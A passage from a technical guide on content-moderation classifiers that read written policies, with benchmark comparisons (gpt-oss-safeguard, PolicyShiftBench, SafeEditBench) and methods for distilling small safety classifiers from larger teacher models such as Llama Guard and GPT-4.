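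Zentropi uses a related method for its CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator) models. It trains them on the same post under several policies that require contradictory labels, so a model that memorises which posts are bad will fail. *CoPE-B-A4B* describes a version that Zentropi built on Google's Gemma 4. The model has 25.2 billion parameters, uses 3.8 billion at a time, and answers with a single 0 or 1. It works best with policies in US English and can't apply several labels at once. *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) introduces a successor that answers several policy questions in one pass. On Zentropi's own test of how well models follow a policy, the score rose from 0.634 to 0.766.

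Musubi's PolicyLM-1.7B also reads a policy and scores several categories in one pass. Ponak and colleagues describe it as fast enough for live chat, where developers have long had to use fixed categories.

### How much of OpenAI's internal tool survives release

OpenAI compared the open models with Safety Reasoner, and this comparison is an unusually direct measure of what a developer gets by reusing the open models. In its main test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's verdict was right under every policy. OpenAI also used two public benchmarks: a moderation dataset it released in 2022, and ToxicChat, a collection of user messages to an open-source chatbot.

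| Model | All verdicts correct | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (untuned) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (untuned) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Safety Reasoner scores 19.7 points higher than the untuned 120b model, and the open 120b classifier closes 13.8 points of that gap, or about 70%. The 20b classifier closes about 57% of the gap between the untuned 20b model and Safety Reasoner. Both classifiers also score slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking, a far more capable general model. OpenAI doesn't disclose Safety Reasoner's size, so its remaining lead could come from a larger underlying model, better training, or both.

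The scores look low because an item counts as correct only if every verdict on it is right. Suppose there are seven policies and a model gets each verdict right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all seven right 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the time. On the same assumptions, the published scores would correspond to about 91% accuracy per verdict for Safety Reasoner, 90% for the open 120b classifier and 85% for the untuned model. These figures are only illustrative, because OpenAI doesn't give the real number of policies and mistakes on related policies probably occur together. But they suggest that a borrower who applies one policy at a time will see a smaller gap between the models than the published scores imply.

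The public benchmarks support this. The open classifiers match Safety Reasoner on the 2022 set and are within two points of it on ToxicChat. But the untuned chat models aren't far behind on either, so these benchmarks are too easy to show much of what the extra training achieved.

These scores measure accuracy, but Safety Reasoner and the open 120b model could make different mistakes, and OpenAI doesn't report how often their verdicts agree. A developer therefore can't use the open model to predict what OpenAI's own system would flag. The developer would also lack the internal policies OpenAI used on the 2022 set, because they don't come with the weights.

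OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests considering one for more complex risks. A written policy is a better fit when a developer has few examples, the rules change often or the harm is new. Slow verdicts matter less if a small classifier first selects the content worth checking, as OpenAI does internally.

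### Policies that a developer may copy

Policies already written for a classifier need the least work. In March 2026, OpenAI published six such policies for services with teenage users, covering graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, and the organisation everyone.ai contributed to them. Anyone may copy, translate and adapt the texts, which the repository's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* places under the Apache 2.0 licence together with OpenAI's usage policy.

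OpenAI warns that the six policies don't reflect the full extent of its internal ones. A developer who runs them on gpt-oss-safeguard shouldn't expect the same classifications that ChatGPT's own safeguards would produce, even though OpenAI published both the policies and the model.

OpenAI distributes these policies through the ROOST Model Community. everyone.ai has written one about chatbots that encourage exclusivity or overreliance. Zentropi publishes seven reference policies for the harms its models handle best and tells developers to adapt them to their own platforms.

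Frontier labs also publish much longer documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values and judgement Anthropic wants Claude to have. OpenAI placed the Model Spec in the public domain in February 2025, and Anthropic did the same with the constitution in January 2026. Both used CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up copyright, so anyone may copy or change these texts without asking permission.

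Both documents describe how a model should act, so neither works as a classifier policy without a rewrite. For example, an instruction to answer medical questions carefully doesn't define which answers break a rule. A developer would have to turn it into a test of the content, such as "the answer recommends a dose of a prescription drug without advising the user to consult a clinician". Much of the constitution consists of reasons and appeals to judgement, so it yields few such tests for its length. Its short list of things Claude must never do is the easiest part to convert.

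MLCommons's hazard taxonomy is closer to what a classifier needs because it sorts content into categories. Llama Guard 4 uses it, and *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) adapted the ten domains of its benchmark from it. This reuse of the categories doesn't establish who may copy the full definitions, so a developer should check the terms on MLCommons's own document. The developer can largely avoid the question by writing new definitions for the same categories, since copyright protects the wording of a definition and not the idea of a fraud category. The developer would have to add exceptions and examples in any case.

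### Turning a text into rules a classifier can apply

OpenAI recommends a policy with four parts: instructions for the model, definitions of key terms, criteria for violating and non-violating content, and four to six short examples near the boundary. The instructions should state the exact output format, and the policy should repeat it just before the examples. OpenAI advises against words such as "generally" and "usually" because they cause false positives and confusion. If two rules can conflict, the policy has to state which one takes precedence. It should also call for a person to review unclear cases.

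For the sexual-health forum, the definition might read: "A description of assault narrates a non-consensual sexual act in detail." Violating content would include fiction that does this. Permitted content would include questions about sex, contraception or infection, however explicit, and a user's statement that an assault happened. A survivor's detailed account is harder to classify because it fits the definition, yet the forum may want to keep it, perhaps behind a warning. The forum can't get the answer from a borrowed taxonomy, and if it leaves the question open, how these accounts are classified will depend on the model.

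OpenAI's early tests suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, roughly a page, although the model can give reasonable results with about 10,000. The Model Spec and the constitution are both far longer than a page, so a developer would do better to write a short policy for each harm, using the relevant parts of those documents.

Putting several short policies in one prompt saves computing, but OpenAI found that each added policy causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. Checking the policies separately avoids this loss but requires one call per policy.

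Even published examples need checking. The sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide gives two different output formats. The first is the label VALID or INVALID. The second, further down, uses two codes, one for spam in the content and one for a request to produce spam. A developer who pasted the policy in unchanged could get answers in either format. The policy is quick to fix, but software written for only one format would fail until someone noticed the problem.

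### Tests with interacting and unfamiliar rules

A classifier that scores well on one clear policy may still struggle with a policy that has many rules. Zhang and colleagues tested models on 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policies have about 16 rules that don't affect one another. The next have about 29, including exceptions that cancel a rule and conditions that make one stricter. The hardest have about 33 and express similar relationships through invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it has already learned about safety. For each policy, the model had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually five to seven of them.

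| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

With the whole policy in its prompt, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never gave a fully correct answer once the rules had exceptions. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time, it did better than GPT-5.5 had done with the whole policy. It therefore struggles more to combine many rules than to understand each one. The one-rule test was also easier because each rule came with its relevant exceptions, which a developer would have to organise in advance.

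This method takes a lot of compute because each rule requires its own call. A policy with 29 rules requires 29 calls per item, or 29 million calls a day for the earlier example's platform, which handles a million messages a day. If a small classifier screened the messages first and passed on only the 24,400 flagged in that example, the total would fall to about 700,000 calls a day.

The percentages exaggerate how often a platform would make the wrong decision, because most platforms only need to know whether a post breaks any rule. If a model finds five of six violations, it fails this test, but the platform would still remove the post. A platform that tells users which rule they broke does need the right one. Some of the labels may also be wrong. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and human experts agreed with just over 90% of the labels they reviewed. However, the fall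 from 38.6% to 2.0% is too large for wrong labels to explain.

The errors show where to simplify a policy. When the rules were independent, models often matched a keyword and overlooked who had said it or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea. When the rules had exceptions, models often applied an exception because a phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't apply. A developer can reduce this risk by writing narrow exceptions and giving an example of a case that looks like an exception but isn't.

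DynaBench and PolicyGuardBench cover other kinds of rules. DynaBench checks conversations against user-written rules, many of them about style, such as a ban on emojis. PolicyGuardBench checks whether an AI agent complied with a policy. Pham and colleagues ran several models on both benchmarks.

| Model | F1, DynaBench | F1, PolicyGuardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.9 | 81.8 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 75.5 | 59.3 |
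| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.3 | 63.0 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 72.0 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 70.4 | 8.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 13.2 | 59.5 |

DynaGuard and PolicyGuard each beat the other on the benchmark built by its own makers. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results on unseen rules, but those rules resemble its training rules more than a safety policy does. When Zhang and colleagues gave the larger DynaGuard-8B one independent safety rule at a time, it found the exact set of violations in only 6.5% of conversations, compared with 46.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. A developer should therefore look for results on rules like its own.

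### Tests that change the policy and keep the content

Song and colleagues designed PolicyShiftBench to show whether a classifier uses the policy it is given or relies on its built-in judgement. The benchmark has 265 images, each paired with about seven or eight sets of policies. One policy might allow nudity in medical images, for example, while a family-safe policy blocks it everywhere.

The Policy Shift Score uses pairs of questions in which the same image should pass under one policy and fail under another. The score is the share of pairs for which a model answers both questions correctly, averaged over groups of questions about the same image and type of risk. On a test set in which half the answers should be "block", a model that blocked everything would have an F1 of 67 and a Policy Shift Score of zero. A model that flipped a coin for each answer would get about 25% of the pairs right.

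Many classifiers had a Policy Shift Score below 25, the score expected from flipping a coin. A coin-flipper would do somewhat worse in practice, because the benchmark also asks which category an image violates. A score far below 25 means that a model tends to give the same answer under both policies. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, an open classifier that writes out its reasoning, scored 3.2 despite an F1 of 59.2. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6, which is unsurprising for a model with fixed categories. Among closed general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8, GPT-5.4 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash 50.6.

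Song and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.1, partly because they trained it on pairs in which the same image appears under a permissive policy and a restrictive one. When they removed the part of the training that compares the two, its average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2. CoPE and Shieldstral use similar contrasts, so three separate teams have found that such contrasts help teach a model to follow the policy.

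Written reasoning had mixed effects. Song and colleagues' model did worse, with an average F1 of 64.6, when they trained it to reason before answering. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, more reasoning effort helped GPT-5.5 considerably with invented concepts but hardly at all with independent rules. A developer with a few simple rules may gain little from a slow reasoning model, while one whose rules have many exceptions has more reason to use one.

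SafeEditBench, introduced in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), also applies different policies to the same images. It contains 62 unsafe images and a nearly identical safe edit of each, all labeled by people under five policies. The most permissive policy allows every image, and the strictest forbids 59% of them, including pictures of a kiss.

The permissive policy gives the clearest result, because every flag under it is a mistake. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, flagged 53% of the images. Google's ShieldGemma 2 flagged 55%, and QwenGuard-7B, a specialised safety classifier, flagged 84%. Llama Guard flagged none, but it also had an F1 of zero under three of the other four policies, so it was probably flagging very little under any policy.

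Piao and colleagues conclude that models do well when a policy matches their built-in idea of safety and badly when it doesn't. The results under the permissive policy support this, but the F1 scores under the other policies are harder to interpret because the share of forbidden images varies from policy to policy. Under the strictest policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has an F1 of 70, while a model that flagged every image would get 74.

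Training a model further on one set of rules can make it worse at following different ones. On the benchmark that matched its training, QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6 and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 57.1. On SafeEditBench, QwenGuard-7B scored only 32.8, while the base model scored 48.7. Reinforcement learning on the same data raised the first score to 71.8 with a smaller drop on SafeEditBench, to 45.6. A developer who fine-tunes a policy-reading classifier on its current rules should therefore also test it on different rules, to learn before the next policy change whether it still follows edits.

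### Why the same policy gives different verdicts

Two platforms that share a policy may still enforce it differently, even if both use models designed to read written policies. Zentropi tested many models on the same posts and policies and published each model's precision and recall. Recall divided by precision is proportional to the number of posts a model flagged. By this measure, under Zentropi's toxic speech policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flagged about 1.8 times as many posts as CoPE-B-A4B, and GPT-5-mini flagged about 2.8 times as many.

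This comparison holds whether or not Zentropi's labels are right, because it only counts flags. The accuracy scores call for more caution. CoPE-B-A4B had an average F1 of 0.81, against 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, but Zentropi drew the test from the same internal dataset as its training examples. The test is also small. The published recall figures for violence are consistent with only about 39 violating posts, so one post would change recall by more than two points.

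Part of the disagreement comes from what the models learned in training to treat as harmful, as in SafeEditBench. If a policy doesn't define a term such as "graphic", a model has to interpret it based on its training, so models trained differently will apply it differently. Clear definitions and boundary examples reduce this effect, but a model can still flag content that the rules plainly allow, as happened under SafeEditBench's permissive policy.

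Models also differ in how closely they follow the details of a written policy. Baseten's *PolicyLM*, which documents a smaller 1-billion-parameter version of Musubi's classifier, warns that the model applies a custom policy as a whole and doesn't reliably track edits to single clauses. If the sexual-health forum added one sentence to permit survivors' accounts, such a model might keep flagging them. The 1.7-billion-parameter version may do better, and a developer can easily check by running the same posts through it before and after an edit.

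Settings cause further differences. A platform that runs gpt-oss-safeguard at low reasoning effort may get different verdicts from one that runs it at high effort. If a model outputs a score, platforms that choose different thresholds will enforce the same policy more or less strictly.

Even a new version of the same model can change the results. Zentropi tells developers who move from CoPE-A to CoPE-B to reset their thresholds, because the newer model is more confident on average. It also tells them to revise their policies, because the newer model detects distinctions that the older one missed. On sexual content, CoPE-B-A4B's precision was 0.69, compared with 0.98 for CoPE-A, and Zentropi's remedy is a better-matched policy. An organisation that shares a policy should also publish the model version, the settings and the labelled examples it used for testing, so that others can check whether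 the text produces the same verdicts on their own systems.

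## Training a small classifier on a frontier model's judgements

A large model that reads a written policy can be too slow or too expensive to check every message on a busy platform. With distillation, the large model (the teacher) only labels the training examples. The small classifier trained on them (the student) then checks messages by itself, often on hardware that couldn't run the teacher at a useful speed.

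The teacher may be a closed frontier model such as GPT-4 or an open classifier such as Llama Guard. A closed model's provider may forbid training a classifier on the model's outputs, so a developer should check the terms before starting.

### From raw prompts to a tested student

Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, describe the whole process for classifiers that run without a GPU. They first gathered about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. A developer can also use prompts from its own traffic or have a language model write them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open classifier, warns that model-written prompts tend to be cleaner and more uniform than real ones, so a small classifier can score well on them and still do badly with real users.

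Next, the teacher labels the prompts. Cruz Filho and colleagues tested several candidates and chose Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which had the best F1 and the fewest false positives. It labelled 3.4 prompts a second on a GPU with 8 GB of memory, so the whole set took about eight hours.

A developer should check these labels before training on them. *Protect* (2025), which describes a set of classifiers for businesses, reports that its teacher model changed about 21% of the original labels in the training data. The paper describes the changes mainly as corrections of harmless items wrongly labelled as violations. Some may instead show that the teacher applies different rules from the original labellers, and only a person reading a sample can tell which is the case.

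The student then trains on the labelled prompts. In Cruz Filho and colleagues' data, about 68% of examples were safe and only about 1,300 concerned self-harm, so a student could do well in training without learning to detect self-harm. To prevent this, Cruz Filho and colleagues weighted rare categories more heavily, with self-harm examples counting about nine times as much as normal. When they removed the weights from their smallest student, its F1 on self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20, and its recall across all harms fell from 49% to 26%. None of the other parts of the recipe they tested made a clear difference.

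Finally, the developer compares teacher and student on examples that neither trained on. Cruz Filho and colleagues used 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, with labels from the original benchmarks. If the teacher had labelled the test set too, the scores would have measured only how well the student agreed with the teacher.

### Hard and soft labels

During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the student's output is from its target. If the teacher gives only a verdict, known as a hard label, the loss for one example is the cross-entropy:

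L_hard = −[c log q + (1 − c) log(1 − q)].

Here c is the label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), q is the student's probability that the example is unsafe, and log is the natural logarithm. If the label is "unsafe", a student that outputs 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, and one that outputs 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30.

Some teachers also reveal their probabilities, which serve as soft labels. A teacher that is 55% sure and one that is 99% sure give the same hard label, but their soft labels differ. The usual loss, which goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), combines both kinds:

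L = λ L_hard + (1 − λ) T² KL(p ‖ s), where KL(p ‖ s) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / s_k).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the teacher's probability for each class k, p_k, with the student's, s_k. It is zero if they match and grows as they differ more. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the hard label counts.

T is the temperature, which softens both sets of probabilities. A model gives each class a raw score z_k, and its probability at temperature T is exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), summed over all classes j. If the score for "unsafe" is 4 points above the score for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 98% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 4. Softer probabilities also have less effect on the student's parameters, so the loss is multiplied by T² to compensate. *Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (2026) uses a version of this loss to sort requests into 60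 classes, where soft labels can show which classes the teacher treats as similar. Soft labels add less information when the only classes are safe and unsafe, because one probability determines the other.

The hard label c can come from a human reviewer or an existing dataset instead of the teacher. This gives the student information that the teacher lacks.

For students that generate text, the direction of the KL divergence also matters. Minimising KL(p ‖ s) makes the student cover every output to which the teacher gives high probability, which can spread the student's own probability too thinly. Minimising KL(s ‖ p) makes it concentrate on the teacher's most likely outputs and give little probability to the rest. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) combines both directions to distil a guard with 8 billion parameters into one with 0.6 billion.

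### Fidelity and accuracy

Suppose a teacher is right on 90% of safe-or-unsafe decisions and the student agrees with it on 95%. On the remaining 5%, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two possible answers. If the teacher is right on all of these, the student's accuracy is 90 − 5 = 85%. If the student is right on all of them, its accuracy is 90 + 5 = 95%. If the disagreements are unrelated to the teacher's mistakes, the student's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%. In general, for a teacher with accuracy a and a student with fidelity f, where a + f is at least 1, the student's accuracy lies between a + f − 1 and 1 − |a − f|.

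By the same figures, the teacher is wrong on 10% of decisions and the student disagrees with it on only 5%, so the student must repeat at least half of the teacher's mistakes.

Accuracy scores say much less about fidelity. Cruz Filho and colleagues' results show how wide the gap can be.

| Classifier | Parameters | Recall | False-positive rate | Average F1 by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | 0.556 |
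| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 0.503 |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 0.500 |

The Qwen2.5 student's recall is within three points of its teacher's, but the two could agree on anywhere from 44% to 97% of the harmful prompts, depending on how many of their misses overlap. A developer who needs a faithful copy has to compare the two models' verdicts on each prompt.

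Overall agreement can also mislead when harm is rare. In the earlier example of a platform with a million messages a day, the classifier flags 24,400. A student that never flagged anything would agree with it 97.6% of the time. A developer should therefore measure fidelity separately on the messages the teacher flags and on those it passes. This requires no human labels, so it is easy to do on the developer's own traffic.

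Research outside safety suggests that students rarely copy their teachers perfectly. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students trained to classify images often gave very different predictions from their teachers, even when a student had the same architecture as its teacher and could have matched it exactly. In one same-architecture test, more training images raised fidelity (agreement with the teacher) but lowered accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that fidelity always fell short of 100%, although students with higher fidelity gained more from distillation. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between fidelity and performance.

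A student can still inherit a teacher's particular mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a particle physics study, compared 30 teacher–student pairs. In all 30, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher.

### WildGuard and the labels of GPT-4

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to help build an open classifier with 7 billion parameters. Its training set has 86,759 items, made up of 48,783 prompts alone and 37,976 prompts with responses. Language models wrote most of the prompts, in harmful and harmless versions, and several chat models then wrote both refusing and complying responses. GPT-4 labelled these items for harm in the prompt, harm in the response and refusal, and the team reassigned any items whose labels didn't match what the generating model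 had been asked for.

People labelled a sample of 500 items to check GPT-4's judgements. GPT-4 matched the majority verdict on 92% of items for prompt harm and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for response harm. Response harm was also the hardest task for people, whose labels on a separate test set agreed only moderately.

| Task and test | F1, WildGuard | F1, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, public benchmarks | 86.1 | 84.6 |
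| Harmful responses, public benchmarks | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| Harmful prompts, WildGuard's own test | 88.9 | 87.9 |
| Harmful responses, WildGuard's own test | 75.4 | 77.3 |
| Refusals, WildGuard's own test | 88.6 | 92.4 |

WildGuard roughly matches GPT-4, a strong result for a model that a small company can run itself. But GPT-4 is now old, and a current frontier model would probably do better.

Only 1,888 of WildGuard's training items, about 2%, were prompts that Rao and colleagues took from logs of real conversations and labelled with OpenAI's hosted classifier. Training without them lowered WildGuard's F1 on the real user messages in ToxicChat by 10.3 points. A developer that trains mainly on generated prompts should therefore add at least a small sample of prompts from its own users.

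Later projects have reused these labels, sometimes without accurately reporting how they were made. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes WildGuard's training labels as human-annotated and uses them unchanged, although people fully labelled only the test set and an audit sample. It then adds harm categories labelled by GPT-4.1. A developer who trains on a public dataset may therefore be distilling a closed model without knowing it.

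### HarmAug and generated harmful prompts

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) wanted a classifier small enough to run on a phone. The student was DeBERTa-v3-large, a text encoder with 435 million parameters, and the teacher was Llama Guard 3. Existing datasets covered too narrow a range of harmful prompts, so a student trained on them alone tended to do badly on unfamiliar requests. The team therefore had a small language model write 100,000 new prompts. They paired each prompt with a refusal, a harmful response and an empty response, and the teacher labelled every pair. They then trained the student on these pairs and WildGuard's training set.

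| Benchmark | F1, teacher | F1, student without generated prompts | F1, student with generated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 80.6 | 70.9 | 72.4 |
| ToxicChat | 48.6 | 61.2 | 62.8 |
| HarmBench | 85.5 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| WildGuard's own test | 68.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Average | 70.8 | 72.7 | 73.6 |

The generated prompts raised F1 by less than one point on average. They did more to improve the ranking of content by risk, which matters to a developer that sets its own threshold. The student's area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.796 to 0.836, compared with 0.772 for the teacher. On a rented GPU, the student cost about a quarter as much to run as the teacher.

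Lee and colleagues varied the temperature of the teacher's labels and found that hard labels, which give only the verdict and not its probability, worked best. If this holds for other safety classifiers, a developer loses little by using a teacher that returns only a verdict. The student's size and type mattered more. A DeBERTa with 71 million parameters averaged an F1 of 64.4. Qwen2, a text-generating model with 494 million parameters, averaged 69.1, which was lower than the score of the slightly smaller DeBERTa-large.

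A small student is also easier to update. At first, both teacher and student failed to detect an unfamiliar kind of attack. After brief further training on 25 examples mixed with older data, the student detected most such attacks, while the teacher still performed poorly.

### Training data written from a constitution

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a model writes to fit a set of rules, whereas a teacher model normally labels existing text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls these rules a constitution, which is separate from the document that describes Claude's values. It lists categories of forbidden content and, just as importantly, categories of permitted content. In the chemical weapons version, acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry is allowed.

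A model without safety training wrote prompts for each category, then harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. The team then varied the language, wording and format of the examples, generated further attacks automatically, and added a large pool of harmless text to limit false positives. Each example's label comes mainly from the category it was written for, so the quality of the data depends on whether the model's text fits that category.

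Anthropic trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check responses. The response classifier predicts after every token whether the full response will be harmful, which lets the service stop a response partway through.

Outside testers spent over 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets a model to answer most forbidden questions in a field. That version refused too many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of attacks in an automated test, while the same chat model without classifiers blocked 14%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Wrong refusals increased more for chemistry questions, so the increase would affect a chemistry tutoring service more than most services.

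The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), keeps the synthetic training data but replaces separate checks with classifiers that read each response together with its prompt. A classifier that uses very little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic and used about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

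These figures come from a narrow domain, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where few ordinary users have reason to ask for anything close to prohibited content. A general moderation classifier has to separate insults from jokes and sexual health from pornography, so a smaller developer building one shouldn't expect the same false-positive rate. Anthropic hasn't released these classifiers, but the method is public.

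*HaloGuard 1.0* applies this method to general moderation. Astroware AI, a US company, wrote 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories and generated 1,259,451 examples in 46 languages. Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose, so the classifier can't rely on alarming words. The resulting open classifiers, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, check prompts but not responses. They reach average F1 scores of 90.9 and 92.0 on seven public prompt benchmarks.

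The smaller model's false-positive rate on those benchmarks is 4.3%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 43,000 messages a day on the million-message platform, though ordinary traffic may be easier to classify than the benchmarks.

For a small developer, the difficult step is generating the harmful examples. Lee and colleagues found that safety-trained models usually refuse to write them. Public datasets avoid this problem, but they use categories that someone else chose.

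### Where students lose most

Students tend to lose the most accuracy on rare categories, because they see few examples of them. In Cruz Filho and colleagues' study, the Qwen2.5 student's largest loss was on self-harm, where F1 fell from the teacher's 0.68 to 0.54. DistilBERT almost matched the teacher on self-harm, but its largest loss was on harmful advice, where F1 fell from 0.42 to 0.31. The test had only 100 self-harm prompts and 76 harmful-advice prompts, so the sizes of these losses are uncertain. Every model, including the teacher, did badly on harmful advice. Its definition overlaps with those of other categories, and a larger student wouldn't fix that.

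Long conversations cause much larger failures. *LongGuard* (2026) placed harmful content among growing amounts of harmless text. As the total rose from about 250 tokens to 32,000, WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to 0.1%, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's fell from 84% to 69%. The comparison doesn't include WildGuard's teacher, so distillation may not be the cause. But students often train on short text. Cruz Filho and colleagues cut prompts to 512 tokens for the teacher and 128 for the Qwen2.5 student, so the student's training included no long conversations. A developer can split long conversations into overlapping pieces, but a harm that builds up slowly may not show in any one piece.

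Other languages have a smaller average effect, but it varies between models. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards that monitor AI agents. A 9-billion-parameter model lost 3.8 points of recall in widely used languages and 5.5 in less common ones. Two 4-billion-parameter models instead blocked more in Swahili and Amharic, and one of them changed its verdict on about 11% of cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 didn't change in any language group. The small guards were therefore less stable across languages than these larger models, and a developer who tests a student only in English could miss such changes.

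Student classifiers handle new topics more easily than new rules. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed some topics of harm from a small classifier's training data and found that it still recognised prompts on those topics as unsafe. The classifier was still judging whether prompts were unsafe, and harmful requests on different topics have much in common. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) tested its two compact classifiers on a different task, sorting bank customers' requests by purpose, and they were right only 8% and 1% of the time. A larger version, trained to keep more of its base model's general ability, reached 59%.

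Students that read policies have the same weakness. *SingGuard* (2026) found that a guard with 2 billion parameters fell furthest behind one with 8 billion on newly written rules, exemptions and rare categories. The paper addresses this with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities on them. The student therefore learns from its own mistakes, not only from the teacher's finished answers.

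New wording can matter as much as new topics. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model was trained on labels chosen by a vote of other Qwen models. It had the highest overall accuracy in Young's comparison but did far worse on new prompts than on public ones. A student model that matches its teacher on familiar prompts may therefore not match it on future ones.

### When a student beats its teacher

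A student is more accurate than its teacher only if it corrects more of the teacher's errors than it introduces. In the example with 95% fidelity, more than half of the disagreements would have to fall on the 10% of items that the teacher gets wrong. If the disagreements were spread at random, only a tenth would. The student therefore usually needs information that the teacher didn't have.

HarmAug's student model beat its teacher, Llama Guard 3, by 2.8 points of average F1, but the generated prompts added only about a third of that lead. The student had also trained on WildGuard's labels, many of them from GPT-4, so it effectively had two teachers. It won on WildGuard's own test and on ToxicChat, and lost on the other two benchmarks. This suggests that a small student can beat a particular teacher on content that resembles the student's other training data.

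WildGuard's lead over GPT-4 on public prompts is also fragile. Most of it comes from the Aegis benchmark, and WildGuard's training data included prompts from Aegis's companion training set. Without Aegis, the lead shrinks from 1.5 points to about 0.6.

Cruz Filho and colleagues report that their Qwen2.5 student raised fewer false alarms than its teacher, but the difference (23 against 29 out of 600 harmless prompts) could easily be chance. The DistilBERT student caught more harmful prompts than the teacher but flagged more than twice as many harmless ones, so it mostly traded more false alarms for more detections. A far simpler model that only counts words and letter sequences had a higher average F1 by category (0.529) than either student. However, it flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts, which the F1 score doesn't reflect because it was calculated only on harmful prompts.

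More convincingly, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more attacks and caused fewer extra refusals than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as a classifier given only written instructions. Training on many examples of one narrow task can outweigh a larger model's general ability. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports a similar result for a guard that compresses its teacher's written reasoning into internal states. The guard, which was trained on the safety decision as well as the reasoning, beat the teacher in most tests and ran 19.4 times faster.

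The most dependable way to get such gains is to use correct labels from another source. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends keeping only the teacher decisions that match known answers, so the student doesn't learn from mistakes those answers can reveal. It says a student typically keeps over 90% of the teacher's accuracy, so if the teacher is right 90% of the time, the student could be right only a little over 81% of the time. A developer with a limited budget for human review could spend it on examples where the teacher and student disagree, because when there are only two possible labels, one of them must be wrong.

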